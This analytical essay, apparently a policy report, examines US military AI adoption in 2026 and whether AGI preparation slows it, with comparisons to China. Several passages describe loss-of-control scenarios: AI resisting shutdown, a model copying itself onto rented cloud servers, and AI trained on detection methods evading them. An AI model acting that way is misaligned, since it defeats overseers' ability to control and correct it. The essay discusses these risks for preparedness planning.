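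Horowitz thought the memorandum was less novel than its author did. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right* (Nguyen and Horowitz, 2026) found more continuity than change from the Biden policy the memorandum replaced. Kane and Chaudhry liked the memorandum's plans for testing, computing and outside experts, but pointed out that these would remain aspirations until Congress funded them.

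GenAI.mil, a chatbot site, was the clearest success of the year. It had 80,000 users at its launch in December 2025 and 1.5 million by mid-June, according to Constantin (2026) in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. Constantin called them daily users, though other reports do not. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported the September announcement of that figure.

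These are large numbers for a department of about three million people, but the Pentagon had made using the site mandatory, so a login is even weaker evidence of adoption than usual. The count of heavy users in Harper's *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (2026) is more informative. If the two September counts are comparable, about a quarter of the people who open the site use it heavily.

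To offer more than a login, the department created a task force, led by an Army captain and an Air Force captain, that places technical experts in units to help them fit the tools into their work. Its early customers included the 82nd Airborne Division (Collins, 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*). This work is slow and personal, and a few teams of experts cannot do it for three million people at once.

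Other parts of the push fell behind schedule. The pace-setting projects were due to give their first demonstrations in July, but Kane and Chaudhry wrote in mid-August that the department had missed the deadline and had not said where the projects stood. The department had also not set up the AI sandbox, the testing team or a body to oversee AI governance, though Congress's deadlines for all three had passed.

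Even GenAI.mil, which had the secretary's full backing, had to wait for new models. When it opened with Google's Gemini in December, officials said that ChatGPT, Grok and Claude would soon follow, but Claude never did. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the other two arrived on August 31, almost nine months later. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) mentions months of security testing for ChatGPT. ChatGPT and Grok are approved only for unclassified work.

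### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on the government's classified networks. It wanted its contract to bar the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. Hegseth's January strategy had given officials 180 days to start writing "any lawful use" into AI contracts, which left little room for compromise.

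When the talks failed, the department labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and told its personnel to remove the company's products from all national security systems. The label had been for foreign adversaries, according to The Cipher Brief, and no American company had received it before. Anthropic sued. In late August, a federal judge called the department's actions "illegal and baseless". In October, however, the company was asking a full appeals court in Washington to rehear its challenge to the label, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

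The immediate result was a setback for adoption. Users of GenAI.mil did not get a model that officials had promised them, and people who could have been connecting new tools had to remove one that worked. Horowitz asked how the United States would benefit from giving up the talent and technology of one of the world's leading AI companies. The Pentagon could answer that relying on a model is dangerous if its maker can limit what commanders do with it. The dispute was about how the military may use a model it already had, not about AGI.

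The dispute probably sped up the adoption of other companies' models. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the department went from one authorized frontier AI vendor to eight on its most highly classified networks on May 1. With eight vendors, a dispute with any one of them does much less damage.

However, the department did not add evaluators, lawyers or other staff to match the increase in vendors. If every vendor releases a new model each quarter, the people who check models for those networks will have to check 32 a year instead of 4. The department can authorize a vendor with one decision, but it lacks the staff for the continuing work of getting that vendor's models into use and keeping them up to date.

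### Thirty days for a new model

Kane and Chaudhry's main objection to the 2026 push is that the 30-day rule outruns testing. They attribute the rule partly to Trump's memorandum, but the public text has no such deadline. It comes from Hegseth's strategy. (Trump also ordered a classified annex, which could contain anything.)

One argument is that the Pentagon's testing methods suit software that does one job and rarely changes. A language model does many jobs, and its maker replaces it every few months. If testers have 30 days, they may learn that the model usually works without learning when it fails. Soldiers would then discover the failures while using it, and some would stop using it. On this argument, skipping tests to field a model sooner would slow its adoption.

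As an example of what can go wrong, Kane and Chaudhry cite the Patriot air defense system, which is much simpler than modern AI and had been tested for decades. In 2003, American Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The batteries worked largely automatically, and their operators had learned to trust them. When the assumptions built into the system failed, the crews had no way to check its sensor readings.

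The comparison doesn't fit most uses of GenAI.mil. A chatbot's mistake on a travel form will not kill anyone, so 30 days may be plenty of time to test it for that use. But the strategy sets the same 30-day goal for tools used in a targeting cell, where it looks reckless.

Hegseth's critics sometimes overstate his focus on speed. Abou-Elias and Hartung, in *The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, write that the department now measures success by how fast it deploys technology, not by how reliable the technology is. Hegseth did make speed the focus of the monthly reports, but he also told the CDAO to measure how AI affects missions and to use the results in deciding which projects to fund. That instruction doesn't show whether anyone has measured those effects well.

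The Barrier Removal Board's power to waive requirements is also limited. Courtney points out in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that program managers have to meet the 30-day requirement while obeying binding provisions of the 2026 defense act. If they cannot do both, they have to follow the act.

Kane and Chaudhry want some approvals to go faster. They would give frequently updated models a provisional security authorization and then monitor them continuously, because a model may be obsolete by the time a normal review ends. They would not relax the separate tests of whether the model works. Their position is close to Plumb and Horowitz's view that speed and responsibility can go together. But Plumb and Horowitz assumed in 2025 that the Pentagon had adequate safeguards, and a year later Kane and Chaudhry found that it had too few people to run them.

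GAO's October report appears to support Plumb and Horowitz's warning that the CDAO's move would get in the way of adoption. The CDAO's Responsible AI Division is supposed to speed up adoption by testing AI to make it trustworthy and by removing unnecessary rules. A 2023 memo allowed the division 10 positions, but it had filled only three as of February 2026. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) also led with that figure. CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office restructured after its move.

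The move does not explain everything GAO found. A council that coordinates responsible AI across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, so the lapse began well before the CDAO moved. Officials from four parts of the department said they ran into problems during the gap that the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, was building its own oversight system and had trouble learning how others did it. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete.

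Seven empty posts can matter even in a department of three million people. If each of the 378 uses of AI that the department reported in February needed advice from the division, its three staff would have 126 apiece, compared with about 38 if all 10 posts were filled. The real burden is probably smaller because the individual services do most of the work themselves, though the Marine Corps told GAO that the responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks.

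### Reading 2026 as a test

GenAI.mil grew quickly in a year when people in Washington talked about AGI more than ever. That growth is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the critics' claim that preparing for AGI delays the military use of existing AI.

A weaker version of the claim could still be true, because nobody knows how fast adoption would have gone without the other changes that happened at the same time. The models improved, the United States went to war with Iran, and Hegseth ordered people to use the site. These could have sped up adoption by more than preparing for AGI slowed it. Talk of AGI may even have helped, if fear of falling behind in a race made officials more willing to approve new uses of AI.

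It is also possible that talk about AGI increased in 2026 but preparation for it did not. If the AGI committee never met, there was hardly any preparation, so the year provides little evidence about how much staff time preparation takes. It is a better test of whether AGI distracts leaders.

The obstacles to adoption all have documented causes other than AGI planning. Security testing delayed ChatGPT, a contract dispute kept Claude out, and the restructuring of the CDAO left posts empty. But none of the investigators was looking for delays caused by AGI planning. GAO had asked about responsible AI, so an official whose best engineer was away on an AGI study might not have mentioned it. Chaudhry, who works for an AI safety group, also has less reason than Horowitz to look for harm from AGI planning.

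GAO's findings include one example of AI work competing for officials' attention. CDAO officials told auditors that the responsible AI council had stopped meeting because of other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. As the critics' argument would predict, the officials were too busy for something useful, but the work that displaced the council's meetings was for AI that already existed.

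A proper test would compare Pentagon offices that lend staff to the AGI committee with offices that do not, and check whether security approvals, contracts and test reports slow down only in the offices that lend staff. Researchers would need many cases, because an ordinary authorization takes 12 to 18 months and a three-week delay caused by AGI work would be easy to miss.

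## Does China's emphasis on adoption support the argument?

Critics of AGI preparation could make their case much stronger with an example of a great power that ignored AGI and got existing AI to its troops faster. They often cite China as that example. Horowitz and Kahn made the comparison in 2025, and several later writers use it as their main argument.

Graylin gives the fullest version in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. He has worked in the technology business in both countries for decades and is a fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis. He argues that Washington is racing toward a finish line that does not exist, while Chinese companies deploy "good enough" AI on a massive scale. ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, has more than 100 million daily users, Alibaba's Qwen models have over 700 million downloads, and China accounts for 54 percent of the world's industrial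 robot installations.

The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* gives the same figures, some word for word, so the two articles amount to one piece of evidence. Jan Krikke makes a milder claim in Asia Times. He says Beijing has put deployment first "while not ignoring advanced research", and that America's focus on frontier models sometimes detracts from adoption.

Graylin explains his view with the stag hunt, a problem from game theory. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but each can catch a hare alone. A hunter who goes after the stag alone catches nothing. In Graylin's version, America is hunting the stag (superintelligence) by itself, while China collects hares.

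The analogy assumes that a country can't pursue superintelligence and adopt existing AI at the same time, which is what critics need to prove. A hunter can only be in one place, but a large country can pay some people to build new models and others to install existing ones. Graylin also gives no reason why building superintelligence would take two countries, as catching the stag takes two hunters.

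### The AI Plus plan

China's main policy for spreading AI is the "Artificial Intelligence+" initiative, or AI Plus. The State Council, China's cabinet, set it out in August in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). The policy covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. Its proposed uses of AI range from farm drones to virtual teachers and care for the elderly.

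China wants the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The smart devices include internet-connected cars, AI-powered phones and computers, robots, home appliances and wearables.

The State Council did not specify what these are percentages of. They could refer to people, companies or devices sold. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* also notes that there is no guidance on how to measure penetration. If 800,000 of a city's million adults own a phone with AI built in and 100,000 use an AI agent at work, the city could report a rate of either 80 percent or 10 percent.

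Local governments have a reason to choose the higher number. In its AI Plus action plan (2025), Chongqing promised to pass 70 percent in 2026, a year before the national deadline, and 80 percent in 2027. If Chongqing succeeds, many of its residents will own devices that can run AI. But people can own such a device, or log in to GenAI.mil, without changing how they work.

AI Plus does not cover the military. The State Council addressed it to provincial governments and its own ministries, and put the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, in charge of coordination. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), take their orders from the Central Military Commission, not the State Council. The plan's closest reference to defense is a line about using AI for "maintaining and shaping national security", in a passage about policing and disaster response.

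Neither the AI Plus plan nor Hegseth's January 2026 strategy for the American military mentions AGI. If critics take that omission as a sign that China is focused on adoption, the same reasoning applies to the United States. AI Plus also supports research on new model designs, AI chips and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, which a country trying to build AGI would want.

### What the Chinese military is buying

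The PLA publishes many of its requests to companies, partly to reach firms outside the traditional defense industry. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted software to find American ships and submarines, combine data from many sensors, make deepfakes, and control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away. Most budgets were small, and contractors often had only three to six months to deliver.

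This is the kind of quick experimentation that critics want from the Pentagon. But a request is only the first step in getting a tool to a unit, and Probasco and colleagues could not determine whether the PLA adopted any of what it asked for. They also counted requests rather than systems, and one project could appear more than once because the count includes both notices that the PLA intends to buy something and the later calls for bids.

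The short deadlines are also easy to misuse. Three to six months is how long a Chinese contractor has to finish its work, so it can't be compared with how long an American system waits for security approval. The PLA may have its own slow approval process after delivery.

Contracts are better evidence than requests. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* covers 2,857 award notices for AI-related contracts from the same two years. The contracts went to 1,560 organizations. Among the 338 that won at least twice, companies from outside the traditional defense industry won the most contracts, 764. Yet 11 of the 15 biggest winners were state-owned companies or research institutes tied to the military. Newer firms still face barriers, such as the requirement in many PLA requests that bidders have been in business for at least three years.

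There is little to compare these numbers with. An earlier CSET study compared American and Chinese military AI contracts, but it used records from 2020, when the pandemic disrupted purchasing, and included only 119 Chinese contracts.

### What the PLA can use

The PLA calls its adoption of AI "intelligentization". It is the third stage of a modernization plan, after buying modern weapons and connecting them to networks. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles published in PLA-related journals and newspapers between January 2024 and July 2025, and also looks for reports of real use.

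They found reports from several regions of units using AI to manage supplies, and many accounts of AI in education and simulated training. They found only concepts for faster battlefield decisions and for groups of machines that work together, though PLA authors often write about both. Secrecy could explain some of this, since an army has more reason to hide a targeting system than a warehouse program. But the PLA displayed its unmanned forces at the military parade of September 2025, and state media advertised its use of simulation to rehearse the parade.

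PLA researchers complain about a lack of real-world data. They have few recordings from underwater, where sensors work poorly, and little data on complex air combat. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its military can't collect this data the way the Americans and Ukrainians do. Some suggest using simulated data instead, but a model trained on it learns any mistakes the simulation's designers made about real combat.

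Training is another problem. The PLA uses the phrase "five incapables" for officers who struggle with tasks such as judging a situation, making their own decisions and handling surprises. It hopes that AI will make up for these weaknesses. According to Wang and colleagues, however, an instructor at a PLA command college warned that the results depend on the quality of the users, who have to ask the right questions and understand the software's limits. Officers who can't judge a situation without AI will have trouble noticing its mistakes.

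In 2024, CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* found Chinese experts worried about the PLA's data management and its weak standards and testing. A Chinese military article in 2026 warned that advanced equipment is just "cold steel" if troops cannot operate it, according to The Star's *Can PLA training catch up with China's rapid weapon development?* (2026). That article did not name the units or indicate how common the problem was.

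These complaints are very similar to those about the Pentagon, which also has trouble with data, testing and training. If the PLA has these problems without being distracted by AGI, then something else can cause them. AGI preparation could still add some delay in the United States, because we can't tell from complaints how long anything takes. But the similarity is one more reason to think that the main causes of delay are something other than AGI preparation.

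The PLA may have made progress since the period that Wang and colleagues reviewed. The South China Morning Post reports that *PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper, described generative AI as being rapidly integrated into command, intelligence assessment and war games. *PLA Daily* was warning that AI tends to flatter its users and confirm what they already believe. The warning suggests that some officers use such tools, though the report includes no figures.

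### From chatbots to combat units

Graylin's evidence of Chinese success is almost all civilian. On the military, he argues that the advantage may go to whoever can certify and deploy usable systems fastest, and that the American system is at a disadvantage. He supports this with American examples. For China, he says only that government agencies have far fewer testing delays and that officials review AI models before companies release them to the public. The Cipher Brief argues the same way in a few sentences.

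A review before public release is a poor substitute for military testing. A censor can approve a chatbot for 100 million people without learning whether it can read sonar data or resist false reports from an enemy. Graylin gives no figure for how long the PLA takes to put a model on a secret network.

Civilian AI can still help an army. Wang and colleagues expect the PLA to borrow the inventory software that Chinese factories already use, and they think China's dominance of the commercial drone market puts it in a good position to supply troops by drone. When many companies in a country know how to install AI, its military also has more people to hire. But the PLA would still have to get the software working in its own depots, and that is the slow part in the United States, which has plenty of good civilian AI.

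Graylin's best American example also counts against his argument. He cites reports that the US military planned its Iran operations with a 20-month-old version of Claude because certifying newer versions was too slow. If the reports are accurate, the Pentagon was slow to update its model, but it was also using a large language model in a major war. There is no public sign that the PLA has done anything comparable.

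### Chinese interest in AGI

The claim that China is not chasing AGI is also too simple. Chinese companies are competing close to the frontier. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, ranked fourth of 189 models in one independent comparison, according to an essay by Zhou Li (2026) on the state of AI.

Some of these companies describe their goals much as American ones do. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. That may be a real difference from Silicon Valley, but it is not the difference critics describe.

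The Chinese state could also have an undisclosed AGI project. The procurement studies cover only public documents, so they can't rule this out, but they contain no evidence for it. A project large enough to compete with the leading companies would need huge numbers of chips, a lot of electricity and many well-known researchers, which are harder to hide than a planning committee. Graylin argues that the government knew little about DeepSeek's innovations before the company became famous in January 2025. If so, the state was not directing the most important Chinese AI work then, though it could have taken a closer interest since.

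Chinese officials have also begun to discuss the dangers of very advanced AI. On November 16, 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance*. The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival. It also warns that errors by military AI could quickly escalate a conflict. *Qiushi*'s website ran these warnings again on November 27.

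According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the warning about human survival is one sentence in a long essay that is mostly about international cooperation and the gap between rich and poor countries. The essay does not call for slower development, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy.

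Other official statements are mixed. In February, China Daily interviewed Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, in *Superintelligence development* (2026), under a headline that recommended being slow over being sorry. In September, China dismissed American warnings about AI destroying humanity as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). The same week, AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks. So China is making at least some preparations for AGI while it promotes adoption.

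The PLA itself may match the critics' description better. Wang and colleagues found that its publications paid little attention to the possibility of AI acting outside human control. They call this a potential blind spot, but a critic could reply that PLA researchers are concentrating on tools they can use.

### How much the comparison can bear

The United States is far ahead of China in using AI in combat, as the Iran war showed. But Steckler finds that the US military's use of AI, though growing, is still far from its potential, and that most systems do narrow jobs such as helping people process intelligence data.

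The comparison with China therefore gives little support to the claim that AGI preparation delays military adoption. It does show that a serious rival is experimenting widely with military AI, which is a good reason for the Pentagon to hurry. Probasco and colleagues conclude that America's lead in frontier models does not guarantee that its military will be better at deploying AI. That seems right, but it would be just as true if the Pentagon had never planned for AGI.

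Even proof that the PLA adopted AI faster would not show that preparing for AGI slows the Pentagon, because the two militaries differ in many other ways. For example, Congress controls the Pentagon's budget, while no independent legislature can hold up the PLA's. A useful comparison would measure how long the same kind of tool, such as software that predicts truck breakdowns, takes to get from a signed contract to daily use in a depot in each country. The Chinese notices can supply the contract date for some projects, but the PLA doesn't publish when daily use begins.

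## Why might adoption leave a military unprepared for a sudden jump in AI?

People who want the Pentagon to prepare for AGI mostly agree that it should also adopt existing AI faster. But they argue that a military could become very good at adopting it and still have no plan for when a much more powerful kind of AI appears.

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND made this case in a paper in February 2025, and Mitre presented it to a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity in March. The subcommittee's chairman, Mike Rounds, introduced the bill for an AGI steering committee four months later. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked the senators what the government would do if a leading AI company announced a new model that could, at the touch of a button, do the work of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of human ones.

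A department that was good at adoption would try to get the model. But officials would also need to know whether it could break into American military networks and whether China was about to finish something similar. They might want the company to delay the release while they repaired their own software, and they would have to find a law that let them require this. If nobody had thought about these problems before the announcement, officials would have only until the release date to work them out.

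Mitre and Predd describe five problems that AGI could cause:

1. It might suddenly give one country a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim cannot strike back with one of its own.
2. It might change what wins wars, for example by making forces easier to find than to hide, and so shift the balance of power.
3. It might coach people without expert training through the steps of making dangerous weapons, including malware.
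4. It might act on its own in ways that nobody intended and, in the extreme case, resist attempts to turn it off.
5. The race to build it might make countries so nervous that they start a war over what they think a rival is about to achieve.

Adoption helps most with the second problem. Mitre told the senators that adopting a technology has historically mattered more than being first to the breakthrough, citing a 2010 book by Horowitz. Adoption helps much less with the third and fourth problems. For example, the Army's success with supply software would not stop an attack by a terrorist who had used a model to learn how to write destructive malware.

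In a video about his testimony, Mitre recommended that officials learn what the technology can do, get it to military operators to experiment with, and plan for emergencies such as a Chinese breakthrough or a loss of control. He doesn't ask them to choose between adopting existing AI and preparing for AGI. His first two recommendations are consistent with Horowitz and Kahn's essay.

### Planning for something that may not happen

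Mitre and Predd introduce their RAND program on AGI in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*. They write that timelines are uncertain but that AGI is technically credible, and that assuming otherwise risks leaving the country "intellectually bankrupt the moment AGI arrives".

Predd took this further with Matan Chorev in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025), which argues that officials should plan for severe outcomes whether or not they expect them. As evidence, they cite crises that upset recent presidents' plans. George W. Bush meant to reduce America's commitments abroad until the attacks of September 11, 2001. Barack Obama was trying to leave the Middle East when revolutions across the Arab world pulled him back, and Joe Biden wanted a stable relationship with Russia before it invaded Ukraine. Policymakers could see many of the forces behind these events but mostly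 had not planned for the worst forms the events could take.

Chorev and Predd chose three surprises that happened. A fair count would also include disasters that governments prepared for but that never came. Planning can go wrong even when the disaster does come. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) note in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that pandemic influenza topped Britain's official list of risks from 2008 to 2020. When a pandemic came, Britain's preparations had not allowed for a virus that people without symptoms could spread.

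In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) look more closely at what planning costs. Language models drafted most of the text, and people directed and checked it. The report gives the usual argument for preparing early. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, the harm could be severe. If it arrives in 2050, the government has merely hired experts and built ways to test AI sooner than it had to. The report also gives the critics' reply that the money and people could have gone to present problems, and that the argument can justify almost any amount of spending if taken far enough.

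As a rough illustration, suppose there is a 5 percent chance of a jump in AI that would do $100 billion of damage to an unprepared military, and that preparation would prevent 1 percent of this damage. Preparation is then worth 0.05 × 0.01 × $100 billion, or $50 million. That is much more than the $2 million or so that staff for the AI Futures Steering Committee might cost, but only a small fraction of the cost of a $4.6 billion project to train a giant military model.

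All three inputs are guesses, and people can get the answer they want by changing them. For example, a writer who imagines the end of civilization can justify any budget. Lindsay, writing in November 2025, put the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero, which makes preparation worth almost nothing. He also suspects that AI companies and defense contractors profit from frightening stories about AGI. RAND's AGI program, on the other side, takes money from donors such as Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who are well known for funding work on AI risk, though RAND says donors have no influence on its findings.

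The share of the damage that preparation would prevent may be the most important number, though people argue about it least. Sarma and colleagues admit that if the shortest credible forecasts are right, many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time. A new government testing center takes years to build, while a written plan that names who is in charge takes weeks. If a jump is close, the case for preparation is therefore stronger for plans than for institutions.

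### Two clocks

*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, gives a different reason to doubt that adoption is enough. It argues that defense planning depends on how fast the military develops its weapons and how fast science advances, which affects what an enemy might be able to build. As long as the two keep pace, a planner can make a reasonable guess about what a weapon will face during its life.

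In 2020 the Navy began building the first Columbia-class submarine, which will carry nuclear missiles. It should be finished in 2031, and the class should serve until late in the century. The design makes sense if submarines stay hard to find for that long. If AI let a rival do 50 years of research on underwater sensors in five, the submarine could become easy to find early in its service, and better software for the crew would not hide it. Even modest changes to an existing nuclear warhead typically take a decade, according to Generous and colleagues, so the military could not respond quickly by altering what it has.

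They support this with three cases in which AI brought faster progress than before. The first is predicting a protein's shape. In a regular competition, accuracy on the most complex proteins rose from about 14 percent in 1994 to 32 percent in 2016. At that rate, they say, it would have taken until the 2070s to match AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that came close to experimental accuracy in 2020.

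This forecast extends a straight line through two points. A gain of 18 points in 22 years is about 0.8 points a year, which leads to 80 percent accuracy in about 2075. But progress is often faster than a straight line. If accuracy had instead grown by the same proportion each year, about 3.8 percent, it would have reached 80 percent around 2040. AlphaFold was still 20 years early on that assumption, so the example still holds, but the gap is much smaller than the paper's.

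The second case is FourCastNet, an AI weather model whose developers reported that it ran 45,000 times faster than traditional simulations. Generous and colleagues assume that computers double in speed every 18 months. At that rate, a 45,000-fold increase takes about 15.5 doublings, or 23 years, so better hardware alone would have produced the same speedup in 2045 instead of 2022. They note that hardware probably improves more slowly than this. If speed doubled every two years, the date would be 2053.

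However, the comparison leaves out the improvements that programmers would have made to traditional simulations over those 23 years. FourCastNet also learned from decades of weather records, and a team that wanted the same speed for a new kind of weapon might have no comparable records to train a model on.

The third case is materials. Researchers used to find about 2,500 new stable compounds a year. An AI system found nearly 400,000, which would have taken 160 years at the old rate. Most of these are computer predictions, and someone still has to make and test the materials, as Horowitz said of those that AGI might find.

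All three cases are famous successes that Generous and colleagues picked after the fact. The cases show that AI can suddenly speed up a particular field, and that an analyst in 2015 would have had little basis for predicting which one. They don't show how often this happens, or whether it will happen in the fields that matter most for weapons. Generous and colleagues say the effect is uneven, and in November 2025 they knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority.

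The paper's argument about the price of ideas concerns a more distant future. Suppose six mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, produce one promising idea a year for factoring large numbers, which would help to break codes. That idea costs $1.44 million. The paper estimates that AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. If the total is $300, each idea costs 30 cents, and the agents are better value unless their ideas are almost five million times less likely to work.

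This depends on ideas being easy to check. Anyone can check a factorization by multiplying the factors. The paper also counts new ways to identify undersea vehicles among the problems that are easy to check, which seems doubtful, because a real test needs ships and a submarine. Where tests are expensive, most of a thousand ideas a minute would be left waiting to be tested.

Generous and colleagues want the national laboratories to run such agents on a huge scale, in an "AI Factory for Defense Science", to find out what an enemy could discover. Their own laboratory would be an obvious place to put the facility. But like the critics of AGI preparation, they also want defense organizations to use existing frontier models much more widely. Few can, which they blame on a lack of computing and slow procurement.

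### The 30 percent answer

Teddy Collins, the former White House official who questioned Danzig for ChinaTalk, thinks officials can take AI seriously and still underestimate it. While helping to write President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, he talked to many people in the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. They agreed that AI would be a really big deal, but then they would name one well-defined process and say that AI might speed it up by 30 percent in the next 18 months.

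If a headquarters takes 100 hours to plan an operation and spends 20 of them writing documents, AI that cuts the writing time by 30 percent saves six hours. The office can report a success even though the headquarters plans operations much as before. Collins wanted officials to ask bigger questions, such as what would happen if an enemy could plan the same operation in an hour.

Adoption programs tend to produce 30 percent answers. They usually start with a job that people already do, because users can say what they need and testers can measure whether the tool helps, whereas nobody can write requirements for a job that does not exist yet.

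Danzig wants officials to put the present first, but he did not disagree with Collins. He called narrow thinking part of the same problem. When IBM introduced its personal computer, he was a lawyer, and people at his firm thought it would be great for word processing. He said the military thinks as narrowly when it uses AI to assist the pilot or the analyst, which is worthwhile but falls far short of what the technology could change.

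Narrow adoption may be a poor way to foresee a large change, but it leaves an organization with people who can react to one. The law firm that bought computers for word processing already had the machines, and staff who could use them, when better uses came along, while a firm that waited to understand the whole revolution would have had neither.

### Work that adoption leaves undone

Even if every unit had the best AI tools on the market, some tasks would remain, such as tracking rivals. A department that uses an American model every day learns what that model can do, but not what a Chinese company will finish next spring. To estimate that, analysts have to follow chip purchases, power supplies, research papers and hiring. Congress gave the AI Futures Steering Committee part of this job.

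Another way to prepare is to protect model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A thief who copies the file can run the model without paying for the training, and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Adoption may add to this risk, because running a model on a military network's own servers creates another copy of the weights to guard. But AI companies hold most of the copies, so much of this work is theirs.

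Governments also need to rehearse a crisis. RAND runs a series of exercises called "Day After AGI", in which players act as the president's most senior national security officials and recommend a response. An exercise like this can show that two agencies both think they are in charge, or that neither does.

Dealing with AI that escapes human control is the hardest task to imagine. Mengesha and colleagues describe an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Someone would have to notice, and an agency would have to take charge, with the legal power to make the cloud company shut the machines down. Generous and colleagues want the government to prepare teams for this and to study rogue AI on a machine with no connection to other networks. They also worry that companies train AI on the methods people use to catch it, which they compare to giving an enemy the war plans.

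Mengesha and colleagues listed 65 things a government might need to be able to do in an AI crisis, and rated 13 of them against a set of severe scenarios. In the vast majority of cases, they judged that a government could not act in time without preparing beforehand. The ratings were somewhat better for cyberattacks and biological threats than for loss of control, because agencies already exist to deal with the first two.

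These ratings are the opinions of a small team from an AI governance group. The team scored each item at most twice, chose scenarios for their severity, and calls the results illustrative. A panel of emergency managers might well be more confident about improvising.

A Canadian workshop in March 2025 brought together about 30 security officials, researchers and people from industry. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe five possible futures for 2030 and suggest a response to each. For the future in which AI stalls, their response is to "promote adoption." For the more dramatic futures, such as one with a superintelligence that nobody can control, they mostly suggest international agreements. But they also list slow adoption among the threats to national security, because a country that falls behind could decline economically and militarily.

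Many of these tasks fall outside the Pentagon. Intelligence agencies would do much of the tracking, and diplomats would negotiate the agreements. Lawyers who draft shutdown orders would probably not otherwise work on adopting existing AI, such as by connecting Maven to a new database. Machine-learning specialists with security clearances are the exception, because the teams doing the tracking and the teams adopting existing AI both want to hire them.

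### The Mythos test

Something much like Mitre's scenario happened in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at hacking. It found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, and could combine several flaws into one attack. Anthropic withheld the model from general sale and, through Project Glasswing, gave selected technology companies access so that they could repair their own software first.

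The research group Epoch AI tried to measure the jump in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen tests of hacking ability into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

Most of those tests measure how well a model can exploit a flaw that has already been found. It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was also a big advance in finding flaws. Across 21 notable organizations, the number of recorded serious flaws was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million worth of use of the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on them. In curl, software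 that experts had already checked very heavily, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

Observers disagreed about whether Claude Mythos Preview's cyber skills were a break with the past. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz argued that the model was on trend, given its larger size and the time that had passed, but that it had crossed a threshold where these skills became quite scary. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), traced the warning signs back through the models of 2025.

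A planner who extended the trend would have expected Mythos Preview's level of skill around November 2026, seven months after it actually arrived. Those seven months hardly matter, because a new program to deal with it would have had to begin in 2024 to fit the Pentagon's budget cycle. Both Mythos Preview and the steady trend before it were too fast for that cycle, so both amounted to discontinuous jumps for the Pentagon.

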